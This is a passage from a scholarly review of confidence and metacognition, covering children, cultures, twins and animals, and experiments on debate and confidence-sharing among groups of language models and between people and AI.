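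Hertz and colleagues based the client's program on Bayarri and DeGroot's theory, which assumes that clients trust confident advisers only when their confidence proves justified. Because the client could choose between them, advisers had a reason to be accurate, but it was not strong enough to stop them exaggerating. The losing adviser always had something to gain from a bold prediction. Two partners who cannot be replaced lack this motive to exaggerate, but they also lack the incentive to be accurate that the threat of replacement provides.

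Partner choice will not reward accuracy at all if people prefer advisers who agree with them. *Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how an advisee's opinions affect the adviser, and describes an alignment bias. An adviser who sounds surest when she tells her client what he already believes may keep her position for a long time without being well calibrated.

### Payoffs that favour honest reports

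The coordination hypothesis requires either that people gain more from a good joint decision than from prevailing, or that those who exaggerate later lose enough to offset the difference. Hunters who divide their catch equally, see the result the same day and hunt together for years come close to meeting these conditions. People choosing a leader or dividing the carcass afterwards do not, so the same hunter may do best to report his confidence accurately when planning a hunt and inflate it in these other situations.

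Listeners can gain from reports that are not perfectly honest. The helmsman learned something from the lookout's two coarse words, although she always wanted to sound surer than she was. Explicit metacognition could have spread under such conditions, as long as people listened critically. Mahmoodi and colleagues found that pairs tend to give both members' opinions equal weight. Listening this way would reduce the penalty for exaggerating and make honest reporting harder to sustain.

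Nobody has measured these payoffs for early humans. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Johnson and Fowler only speculated that resources were valuable enough, relative to what people would lose by fighting, for overconfidence to evolve, and that Johnson and Fowler's model also allows for underconfidence. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' own experiments, with students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, overconfidence depended heavily on the population, the task and the incentives. These results fit a habit that people adjust to their circumstances better than a fixed bias shared by the whole species, but the experiments cannot show the circumstances in which the habit arose.

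The models of talk would also apply to an animal that signalled its certainty automatically, provided others could interpret the signal and remember how often it was right. The models can show that honest signals of confidence could last once they existed, but they don't explain why humans would have needed a conscious estimate to produce those signals.

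## Evidence from children, cultures, twins and other animals

Shea and colleagues expect that if explicit metacognition is a genetic adaptation for coordination, children everywhere will develop it early and without teaching, and other animals will lack it. Until recently, studies seemed to contradict the prediction that it develops early. They found that children could not accurately report being unsure until about age five or six, years after they had begun to act on their uncertainty.

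### What young children do and what they say

Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, cite experiments in which toddlers and even infants selectively asked for help when they did not know something. An infant who does this uses her uncertainty to get another person's help, although she can't describe that uncertainty. So implicit metacognition can be useful between people as well as within one person, which blurs the division of labour that Shea and colleagues propose. But the infant is also pursuing her own goal, so her request fits the self-control account just as well.

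In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Proust (2019) reviews experiments that distinguish what slightly older children do from what they say. Balcomb and Gerken had three-year-olds learn pairs of items and let them skip questions on a memory test. When the children later had to answer every question, they did better on those they had accepted than on those they had skipped. Paulus and colleagues taught children aged three and a half which animal went with which object, tested them, and asked how sure they were, using a scale of five smiley faces. The children's stated confidence was no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they did not, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had remembered correctly.

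A child who finds a question easy may simply feel pleased and look at a happier face. Proust would not see this as an objection, because she thinks implicit metacognition works through feelings that arise from how smoothly a person's thinking goes, and that these feelings can guide a child who has no concept of knowledge.

Children's best-known failure to report uncertainty comes from the partial ignorance task. A child sees several objects and knows that an experimenter has put one of them in a box, but not which one. When asked whether they know what is in the box, children up to the age of six often say yes and name one of the objects. They answer correctly if they have no idea what the object might be, so they understand the question and can say "I don't know". Perhaps having a possible answer in mind feels to them like knowing.

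### Advising a partner

Meyer and colleagues suspected that children are confused when an experimenter asks whether they know what is hidden, because she hid the object herself and doesn't need their answer. Kim and colleagues had already found that three- and four-year-olds were less likely to tell another person what was in a box when they had only partial information. But the same children still claimed to know when the experimenter asked them directly.

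In Meyer and colleagues' version, an experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a three-sided box and left the room. The child's partner, a second adult, asked the child for help naming the animal. The partner could win a sticker by naming it. The child sat either at a clear window, where she could see the animal, or at a side of the box where she could not. In a warm-up, the children had learned that they and the partner could help each other and that it was all right not to know.

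The first study counted any sign of uncertainty, including a questioning tone or an attempt to peek. The others counted only explicit answers, such as "no" or a shake of the head, when children were asked whether they knew. The table gives the average percentage of trials on which children expressed uncertainty or admitted ignorance.

| Study | Who asks | Side without a clear view | Age | Could not see clearly | Could see |
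|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Partner | Blurry window | 3 | 84% | 21% |
| 1a | Partner | Blurry window | 5 | 89% | 22% |
| 1b | Partner | Blurry window | 3 | 81% | 2% |
| 1b | Partner | Blurry window | 5 | 61% | 6% |
| 2 | Partner | Solid wall | 3 | 63% | 3% |
| 3 | Experimenter who hid the toy | Solid wall | 3 | 45% | 5% |

The four studies included 195 children, and in each one the children clearly distinguished between knowing and not knowing. They did not seem to change their answers just because an adult asked twice. When three-year-olds correctly told a partner that they didn't know, they did so at the first question about 90% of the time.

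These results are good evidence that three-year-olds can report partial ignorance, but it is less clear that having a partner helped them do so. Even without a partner, they admitted ignorance on 45% of trials, compared with 22% and 30% in two earlier studies, so something else about the new task must have helped. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the box made the contrast between knowing and not knowing easier to grasp. They call their control evidence mixed because the advantage of having a partner was not significant in the closest comparison, between the second and third studies (p = 0.11).

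With 32 children in one group and 33 in the other, the margin of error on this 18-point difference is between 17 and 24 points, depending on how consistently each child answered, so the partner could have had no effect or a very large one. The children in the third study were also about six weeks younger on average. Replacing the blurry window with a solid wall also lowered the rate by 18 points, again not significantly (p = 0.10).

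Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. The children without a partner were still talking to someone, so the conditions differed in whether the listener needed the answer. Children may find a sincere question easier to understand than a test question, whatever it is about. Researchers have made the same argument about tests of whether children understand other people's beliefs. In a better experiment, a partner who needs the answer and an examiner who doesn't would each question a separate group, asking some children what colour the hidden toy is and others whether they know which toy it is. If children did better with the partner only on the question about knowing, the effect would be specific to metacognition.

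The studies remove an objection to the coordination hypothesis by showing that children can report uncertainty earlier than most experiments had suggested. They favour it only slightly over the self-control account. They also leave room for cultural learning, since three-year-olds have had plenty of time to hear their parents ask "Are you sure?", and the warm-up taught the children that they could admit ignorance. Neither account explains why five-year-olds admitted ignorance less often than three-year-olds in the stricter test, even though the ability is supposed to improve with age.

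### Teaching people to judge themselves

Heyes and colleagues base their case for cultural learning mainly on education and training. In studies of American and European schoolchildren, teachers showed pupils how to set goals, question themselves and interpret the feeling that a text is hard to read. The pupils then learned more from texts and did better in mathematics, and some of the studies also found improvements in metacognitive sensitivity. Teachers may also pass on such habits unintentionally, since pupils whose teachers spontaneously talked more about checking one's understanding were more aware of their own thinking and used reading strategies more independently.

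Training might teach people to judge themselves, or only to use a particular scale. Carpenter and colleagues gave participants feedback on their confidence in a perceptual task, and the participants' calibration improved both in that task and in a memory task. Heyes and colleagues conclude that what the participants learned was not tied to one kind of behaviour. But the participants may only have learned to raise or lower all their ratings, which would improve calibration in both tasks without improving sensitivity.

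Research on meditation deals with this problem by measuring sensitivity. In one experiment, people randomly assigned to training in mindfulness meditation later had higher metacognitive sensitivity in a memory test than people assigned to advice on nutrition. Experienced meditators also had higher sensitivity than other people when judging their sense of touch, though people who are good at observing themselves may be more likely to take up meditation. Watching one's thoughts seems to improve metacognition more than attending to one's body does.

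These findings are fairly strong evidence that people can learn explicit metacognition from others, but they don't show that people have to learn it that way. Training also strengthens muscles, which nobody acquired through culture. Meditation is a particularly awkward example for anyone who combines cultural learning with the coordination hypothesis. Buddhists have taught and refined it for more than 2,500 years, and a passage that Heyes and colleagues quote describes using it to keep one's beneficial states and remove the harmful ones. A culture can evidently preserve a method of self-observation because it benefits each person who practises it.

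Heyes and colleagues also predict that children will develop better metacognition if their parents often talk about confidence while doing things with them, such as stacking bricks. They base this on research showing that children's mindreading develops differently depending on how much and how their mothers talk about mental states. A correlation would not be enough to show that talking about confidence improves metacognition, because parents who are good at judging themselves may also pass on genes that help their children do the same. Researchers would have to coach some parents to talk about confidence more and compare their children with children whose parents were not coached.

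### Confidence and sensitivity in different countries

Students from the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students from Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Heyes and colleagues do not think this only reflects manners, because when people assess themselves, a brain region involved in metacognition is more active in Westerners than in people from less individualistic cultures. But the difference in brain activity could also mean that people think about themselves differently, even if they judge their answers equally well.

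East Asians are not always less confident than Westerners. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* compared Chinese undergraduates, Israeli undergraduates and members of the general public in Europe and North America on nonverbal problems. The Chinese group was the most confident, and its higher success rate justified that confidence. Average confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether cultures differ in metacognitive ability.

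In 2020, Heyes and colleagues knew of no research comparing metacognitive sensitivity across cultures. Researchers have since tested students in Beijing and London, matched for income, demographics and general intelligence. The two groups were equally good at a perceptual task, but the Beijing students judged their own answers more efficiently. The difference came from how the students processed information after making a mistake. A second experiment replicated this result and found the same advantage when that information was advice from other people instead of another look at the evidence.

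This is the best cross-cultural evidence for the cultural origins hypothesis, because it concerns how well people judged themselves and it held up in a second experiment. It is moderate evidence against the idea that genes fix explicit metacognition at the same level everywhere. But the matching may have missed differences in effort. In *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures*, Chinese students spent longer on the problems than the other groups did, and students who try harder after a mistake may catch more of their errors. It is also unclear whether the Beijing students' advantage came from something they had learned about working with others. They used the same skill to correct themselves with further evidence and with advice, so learning it for either purpose could explain both results.

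*Metacognition and mindreading in young children* found no difference in implicit or explicit metacognition between four-year-olds in Germany and Japan. This fits the prediction that genetic selection would leave little variation between cultures, but it is weak evidence, because a study can fail to find a difference for many reasons and culture may not have had much effect by age four. The Japanese children did worse on mindreading tests, and children who were good at mindreading did not tend to be good at metacognition in either country. This is a problem for Carruthers's mindreading account, unless the children were only reporting what they had seen, which he thinks people can do by introspection.

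### What twins can show

Twin studies can separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the correlation on some ability is r₁ between identical twins and r₂ between fraternal twins. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar environments, a simple estimate of the fraction of variation due to genes is 2(r₁ − r₂). The fraction due to the twins' shared environment, such as their family and its income, is 2r₂ − r₁. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.35, the estimates are 50% for genes and 10% for the shared environment.

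Jiang, Wan and colleagues (2024) applied this method to metacognition with 57 pairs of identical and 48 pairs of fraternal adult twins in Beijing. According to Neuroscience News' *Environment Shapes Emotional Cognitive Abilities More Than Genes*, the twins judged which way a cluster of dots was moving, rated their confidence, and estimated a partner's confidence. Differences in first-order abilities came mainly from genes. The shared environment had a stronger influence on the ability to judge their own confidence and their partner's. Twins whose parents had more education and higher incomes performed similarly whether they were identical or fraternal.

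This is what we would expect if children learned metacognition at home, but the sample is small for a twin study. If both correlations were 0.3, the best estimate would be that genes explained none of the variation, but with this many pairs the margin of error would be about 70 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge modest statistical power, according to PsyPost's *Metacognitive abilities may be more influenced by environment than genetics*. The result would also be unusual because the Beijing twins were adults, and *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development* (2025) concludes that the shared environment has a moderate influence on cognitive abilities while children live at home but none once they leave. Either metacognition is an exception or a larger sample will produce a different result.

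Twin studies of overconfidence are larger, and found little influence of the shared environment. *Heritability of Overconfidence* (Cesarini, 2009) compared how 460 pairs of twins ranked their own intelligence with how they ranked on a test. Genes explained 16–34% of the differences in overconfidence, and the shared environment explained 5–11%. *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence* (Tymula, 2025) tested 1,120 twins. It attributed to genes 19% of the variation in how much people overestimated their performance, and 17% in how much they overrated themselves relative to others. Most of the rest came from experiences that the twins did not share.

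Cesarini's measure makes the genetic share of overconfidence hard to interpret. It subtracts people's actual rank from the rank they claimed, and intelligence is strongly heritable. Even if people guessed their ranks at random, identical twins would have similar overconfidence scores because they have similar test scores.

These studies also measure bias, so they do not contradict the Beijing result about how well people judge themselves. But they are a little surprising if the cultural origins hypothesis is right. People learn how to express confidence from others more obviously than they learn any other part of metacognition, yet growing up in the same family did little to make twins equally overconfident. Perhaps people learn these conventions from their whole society rather than just from their families. Twins from a single country would then differ little because of them, just as a survey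 of one village would not show that people learn their language from those around them.

Twin studies can't settle whether explicit metacognition is a genetic adaptation, because they explain differences between people, not why people have an ability at all. Genes cause people to grow ten fingers, but most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. Similarly, everyone might inherit the capacity for explicit metacognition while their upbringing determines how well they use it. The Beijing study is therefore weak evidence that families influence how good people become at metacognition, and almost no evidence about what metacognition evolved for.

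### Animals that decline, search and bet

In an experiment by Hampton, described in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, rhesus macaques saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials, they could decline the test and receive a less preferred food. They declined more often after long delays, when their memory was worse, and stayed accurate on the tests they chose to take. Macaques also tend to decline when they haven't been shown a picture, according to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*.

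Kornell, Son and Terrace had macaques bet on their answers. After choosing a picture, a monkey touched one of two icons. The high-confidence icon gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the low-confidence icon gave a small reward either way. If the large reward is worth twice as much as the small one, a monkey gains by betting high whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after errors.

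Other animals behave in similar ways. Shea and colleagues cite studies in which apes and monkeys looked for more information when they needed it, and others in which rats and pigeons opted out of tests. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports that, in both a memory task and a perceptual task, the time four monkeys staked on an answer predicted whether it was right.

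Simple learning could explain much of this. A monkey that takes the test after a long delay often gets nothing, while one that declines always gets some food. Monkeys can learn to decline after long delays just as they would learn that a red light means no food, without any information about their own memory. Searching may also have a simpler explanation. An ape that looks into a tube before reaching for food may only be wondering where the food is, not thinking that it doesn't know, which is roughly how Carruthers interprets such behaviour.

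Experimenters have tried to rule out the first explanation by changing the task or recording from single neurons. In some of these experiments, monkeys, rats and pigeons transferred their behaviour to new tests, or their choices followed signals in the brain more closely than anything on the screen. So these animals seem to respond to something about their own processing. But, as Shea and colleagues point out, the response could still be automatic and learned through rewards.

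Proust argues that learning through rewards and metacognition are not really alternatives. Animals can learn from external feedback, such as food, and from internal feedback, such as being more or less confident than they have learned to be in similar situations. An animal that has learned which internal signals predict success, and acts on them, is monitoring its own thinking even if it cannot think about its thoughts. Shea and colleagues' definition of metacognition also includes this case, so the dispute with them is partly about words. The remaining dispute is whether any animal does more than this.

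The existing tasks are unlikely to settle that. As *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* points out, the betting task measures how well an animal's strategic behaviour fits its accuracy, whereas the usual human task asks people to reflect on their own state and report it. If people can bet well without reflecting, monkeys may too. Heyes and colleagues make a similar point about the brain. Temporarily shutting down part of the prefrontal cortex in rats and monkeys can change their metacognitive sensitivity without changing how well they do the task. This suggests that a separate process evaluates their decisions, but that process may still be automatic.

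Together, these findings are strong evidence that many species have implicit metacognition, which suggests that it is useful to an animal acting alone. A comparison of great apes also suggests this. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports no significant differences between species in information-seeking tasks, although orangutans are much more solitary than chimpanzees. The evidence is compatible with Shea and colleagues' claim that only humans have explicit metacognition, but gives it little support, because animals with explicit metacognition could behave the same way in these experiments.

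### Reversing the bet

Shea and colleagues proposed the reversed-wager test in 2014 to tell these possibilities apart. An animal that has learned to bet high when it is probably right would then have to learn to bet high when it is probably wrong. Nobody appears to have published the result of such a test in animals, even though several laboratories have monkeys that already know how to bet.

People can also learn to reverse how they interpret ease of processing. They can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false and, when experimenters make new items easy to process and familiar ones hard, to treat ease as a sign that they have not seen an item before. But they learned this by experiencing the new pattern, so it is no better evidence of explicit metacognition than an animal's slow success on a reversed wager would be.

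Explicit instructions let people change their behaviour faster. A person who is told that the high bet now earns a reward only for wrong answers can change her bets on the next trial. An experimenter cannot tell a monkey this, and even if a monkey learned to reverse its bets quickly, it might only have learned to abandon any rule that stops working.

Young children could take the same test without being told the rule. Many three-year-olds can skip questions they would get wrong, but only some can say that they don't know. If only the children who can say they don't know learned to reverse their bets quickly, the test would be measuring something close to explicit metacognition. If the others learned just as quickly, an animal's success on the test would be much weaker evidence that other species have the human ability.

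## Experiments with groups of language models

People show how sure they are in their voices and movements, so an experimenter can hardly remove confidence from a conversation without changing the rest. This is easier with language models because each model in a group receives only the text that the experimenter passes on. The wording of an argument may still convey how sure a model is, but the experimenter can add or withhold an explicit confidence rating.

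### Debate and voting

In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question separately. Copies of one model can disagree because each generates its words partly at random. Each model or copy then receives the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and answers again. After a set number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one, or another model acts as judge.

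A group of language models can do better than a single model just by voting on the answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much debate adds to that gain. They tested groups of five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, both small models from 2024, on seven sets of questions.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
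| Five copies, best of nine forms of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Longer debates usually did worse than short ones. With Qwen, debate did worse than the vote only because of arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the form of debate that did best overall was right 76% of the time. On the other six sets, that form of debate was 0.2 points ahead. With Llama, the vote was still 2.3 points ahead when arithmetic was excluded. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debates were about equal.

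Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model that works like drawing balls from jars. Suppose each of five copies has a jar with three red balls, for the right answer, and two blue ones, for a wrong answer. Each copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It then adds a ball of the matching colour to its jar for each of the five answers, including its own. On average three of the five answers are right, so a jar ends up with an average of six red balls out of ten, which is still 60%. Some debates move the copies towards the right answer and others move them away, but the average doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

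In this example, debate also makes the vote slightly worse. Before the debate, a majority of the five independent copies is right 68% of the time. After one round, all five jars have the same contents, and the majority is right 67% of the time. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes the same problem in real debates. With each round, the copies work from more similar text and their answers become more correlated, so voting helps less.

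The jar model leaves out the reasons given for answers. A copy that could recognise a correct proof would not treat it as just another answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses Choi and colleagues' result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a majority vote if at least one copy starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. The jar model also doesn't explain Qwen's arithmetic results. A single copy was right 81% of the time, but groups were right only 67% of the time after three rounds of debate in which every copy read every answer. Random drift should not lower accuracy that much.

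Choi and colleagues also forced copies to keep any right answer they gave. Qwen's average accuracy then reached 83.6%, nearly seven points above the vote. This was equivalent to giving each copy a perfect signal of when its answer was right, so the result suggests how much good confidence might add. The figure is too optimistic, though, because copies also kept right answers they had reached by luck. When copies instead used the majority answer to decide what to keep or adopt, accuracy reached 76.3%, no better than voting without debate.

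### Training models to state and use confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, added confidence to debate to try to move it towards right answers. In the jar example, suppose copies are more confident when they are right, so that each adds 0.8 of a ball for a right answer and 0.4 for a wrong one. The expected share of red balls then rises from 60% to about 65% in one round.

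This works only if the copies are more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the *same question*. If all the copies are sure on easy questions and unsure on hard ones, their confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones well overall, but it won't help the group choose when the copies disagree.

Zhu and colleagues used five copies of one model, again Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. In the first round, each copy wrote out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 10. In each of the next four rounds, it received its own previous response and those of the other four, including the ratings, and revised its answer and rating. A majority vote after the fifth round decided the group's answer. Every copy's vote counted equally, so confidence could affect the result only by changing the copies' answers.

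The researchers first trained the models to give better ratings. They started with 5,000 examples, setting the target confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. They then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 difficult questions. The reward was proportional to ln *w* when the answer was right and ln(1 − *w*) when it was wrong, where *w* is the stated confidence converted to a probability. A copy that is right 70% of the time gets −0.61 on average by stating 70%, −0.76 by stating 90% and −0.69 by stating 50%, so it does best by stating its actual accuracy.

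In the next stage, the models practised revising their answers after receiving other copies' responses. The reward was higher if the revised answer was right and the new confidence rating fitted it. During this training, the copies stopped discussing the other responses and gave only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a reward for expressions such as "I agree" and "skeptical". Because the copies were rewarded for sounding as if they were discussing the responses, the transcripts are poor evidence that they used one another's confidence.

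Training did improve the ratings. On difficult questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 22 to 15 percentage points for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for Llama. The area under the type 2 ROC curve rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. Zhu and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.046 for the trained Qwen model. If that score describes the same answers, it must be wrong, because with 58% of answers correct and an area of 0.75, it could not be below about 0.052.

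They also changed how the debates start, in a way that doesn't involve confidence. The program generates ten answers instead of five, then keeps a set of five with as many different answers as possible. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results averaged over six sets of questions on school mathematics, common sense, sentence completion, general knowledge, school science, and graduate-level science.

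| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from diverse answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| The same, with training but no confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Diverse answers and confidence training | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The best test of confidence compares the last row with training without confidence, because in both cases the copies start from diverse answers and learn to pick the best one. Confidence adds 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama, and the version with confidence scores higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons on individual question sets. Diversity improves ordinary debate by 4.6 points for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama, but after confidence training it adds only half a point for Qwen and nothing for Llama.

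These gains are small, and Zhu and colleagues report no margins of error for them. The diverse groups also had an advantage over the vote because they drew on ten first answers instead of five.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from *sharing* confidence. A copy that has learned to rate its own answers may revise them better even if it ignores the other copies' ratings. Experimenters could check by scrambling the ratings before passing them on. If the trained copies did just as well, they were benefiting from their own confidence rather than one another's. Experimenters could also compare the debate with a confidence-weighted vote on the first answers, to see whether the copies needed to debate.

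### Pooling the confidence of two models

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, come closer to making that last comparison. They tested 14 open models, including Llama 3.1, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Six pairs worked on each of five tasks: yes-or-no questions, college-level science questions, detecting hate speech, and two tests of detecting a writer's stance.

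Each of the two models answers, explains its answer and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then reads the other's answer and explanation, but not the other's rating, and answers and rates again. A computer keeps a model's second answer only if the model's confidence has risen by more than a set amount; otherwise it uses the first. The computer pools the two remaining answers by adding log odds, as in the weighted vote that Meyen and colleagues tested.

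Before any of this, the computer uses questions with known answers to convert each model's ratings into probabilities. This is necessary because the average gap between single models' confidence and their accuracy ranged from 17 to 42 points across the five tasks. The gap could reflect overconfidence or underconfidence, but Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that models are systematically overconfident. The conversion solves the problem of the two referees who mean different things by "sure", but it requires questions with known answers, which two people in conversation don't usually have.

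Adding log odds also counts shared evidence twice, so Elahi and colleagues multiply the total by a discount that they fit to questions with known answers. The median discount was 0.65. If two models agree with confidences of 80% and 70% and their evidence is independent, the pair should be 90% confident. The median discount lowers this to 81%, only one percentage point above the first model's confidence.

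The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, which is good evidence that independence is the wrong assumption. The discount is a less direct measure of how much the models share errors. The pair could also become overconfident by keeping an answer because confidence in it has risen, and the discount would correct for that too.

Pooling confidence improved accuracy only slightly. Elahi and colleagues compared each pair of models with the member that had done better on separate questions, using weighted F1, a score that reflects accuracy on each type of answer. Ordinary debate lowered the score by 3 to 8 points on four tasks and raised it by 4 on the science questions. Pooling stated confidence changed it by −0.9 to +3.4 points. The average gain was 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 when the models debated only if they disagreed and confidence wasn't used.

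Pooling was more useful for telling which answers to trust. Elahi and colleagues discarded each system's least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. With stated ratings, pooling beat debate on disagreements in 27 of 30 pairs, by a median of 2.2 points. They conclude that this gain requires both the pooling and the rule for choosing between first and second answers, but pooling seems to account for most of it in their own figures. When they pooled the models' first answers without debate, the median loss was only 0.45 points. With confidence estimated from the probabilities a model gave its own words, the loss was 0.08. Koriat's virtual pairs likewise benefited from confidence without conversation.

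### Giving in to a wrong majority

If models abandon right answers when others disagree, debate can lose information that a vote would have used. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested whether they do in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, using BenchForm, a set of 3,299 reasoning and language questions. A model first answered a question alone, then answered it again after six other participants, scripted by the researchers, had all given the same answer.

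| Model | Gave up a right answer when the six were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when the six were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen2-72B | 29% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61% | 71% |
| Llama-3-70B | 15% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10% | 29% |

GPT-4o gave up 24% of its right answers and Gemma-2-27B gave up 40%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models tended to be more independent, so newer models may have lower rates, though GPT-4o did worse than Llama-3.1-405B.

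Giving in can be the right choice. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right and each of the six is 60% likely to be right, with independent evidence. The odds in favour of the model's answer are 9 / 1.5⁶, or about 0.8, so it should switch. But if the six are copies of one model, their agreement may count for little more than a single opinion. The test doesn't show how sure the six are or where their answers came from, so a model has no good way to decide how much their agreement should count.

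The larger models in the table changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. They may have identified the better answer, or they may have changed their answers less often when their confidence was higher. Either would let debate do better than random drift. Qwen2-7B copied the six almost regardless of which answer was right, so it would have added almost nothing to a vote.

Weng and colleagues also varied how accurate the six others had been in earlier rounds. When the six had answered five earlier rounds correctly and then gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned 38% of its right answers. When they had answered the earlier rounds wrongly and then gave the right answer, Llama-3.1-405B abandoned 43% of its right answers, even though the six agreed with it. Nobody told the models who had been right. Llama seems to have correctly noticed that the others had been unreliable, but used this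 badly by rejecting right answers because the others gave them.

### Unanimous errors

When all the models agree on a wrong answer, their confidence may still reveal the error. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2025 together (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B), mainly on professional and academic questions with ten options. Each model gave a probability for every option. In each of three further rounds, it received a summary of the others' reasoning and probabilities and revised its own.

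The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (24%) they all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Including the questions they had agreed on from the start, they gave about 4,020 unanimous answers, of which 586 were wrong.

Wang and colleagues' method, conformal social choice, is a rule for when to act on the group's answer. It averages the three models' probabilities and uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off. The options above the cut-off should include the right answer on at least 95% of new questions of the same kind. If only one option is above it, the system acts on that option, and if there are several, it passes them to a person. In mathematics the final cut-off was 26%, which left about one option per question. In law it was 0.3%, which left nearly seven of the ten options, so the system passed almost every question to a person.

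After the last round, the method flagged 82% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 32% of the unanimous right ones. About 15% of all unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of those it did not flag. So the models' stated probabilities still helped identify wrong answers when the models all agreed. Most of the benefit came from the probabilities rather than the method, since flagging every answer with an average probability below 95% flagged 79% of the wrong ones and 27% of the right ones.

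The method worked badly in mathematics, where it flagged only 11% of the 35 unanimous errors. Koriat's misleading questions caused the same problem for people.

Wang and colleagues also report that voting after debate was more accurate than voting without it, whereas Choi and colleagues usually found no such improvement. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues used newer models, combined different models in a group, or had the models share their probabilities. Repeating the debate with the probabilities withheld would show whether sharing confidence was responsible.

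### How the models compare with human pairs

The table shows some of the results for people and models side by side. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison of effect sizes.

| Comparison | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Group and its best member | +2.1 points in Koriat's virtual pairs; −5 in Coucke and colleagues' groups | +1.2 points on average in Elahi and colleagues' pairs |
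| Confidence and a simple vote | +9.5 points in Meyen and colleagues' groups of three | +1.7 for Qwen and +2.4 for Llama in Zhu and colleagues' groups of five |
| Unequal partners | Worse than the better member when skill differs greatly | 6.3–41.1% worse even when told who the expert is |

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the five copies in each group were equally good, so no group had a best member. The best-known human counterpart is one person answering the same question several times. With both diversity and confidence training, the groups were more accurate than one copy by 4.6 points for Qwen and 5.4 for Llama. Voting alone gave about 60% of that gain.

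Confidence adds less in groups of five than in pairs, as Migdał and colleagues' formulas showed, because five copies can usually settle a disagreement by voting. Meyen and colleagues' larger figure is also partly due to their choice of trials, half of which favoured confidence over a majority vote.

For both people and models, it is hard to show that exchanging confidence adds anything to a calculation based on private ratings. In Meyen and colleagues' study, people's discussions did no better than a weighted vote. In Elahi and colleagues' study, models gained little from debating before a computer pooled their ratings. Zhu and colleagues report the results that most favour exchange, but they did not compare it with a calculation based on private ratings.

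*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports the losses in the last row. Its teams of models compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's instead of following the expert, and larger teams did so more. Compromising also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead. The paper contrasts them with human teams, but the equality bias that Mahmoodi and colleagues found in people is a similar fault. Both the models and the people had information about who was better, but having it was not enough to make them use it.

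## Experiments with people who decide together with AI

Two people who decide together can each adjust to how the other expresses confidence, but a person working with an AI system usually has to do all the adjusting. The system may state its confidence as a percentage, or give only an answer with an explanation, and she has to work out how far to trust it.

Earlier experiments gave little reason to think that showing an AI's confidence as a percentage helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Whether people saw the AI's confidence made no significant difference, but this comparison is crude because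 it doesn't account for how informative the confidence was.

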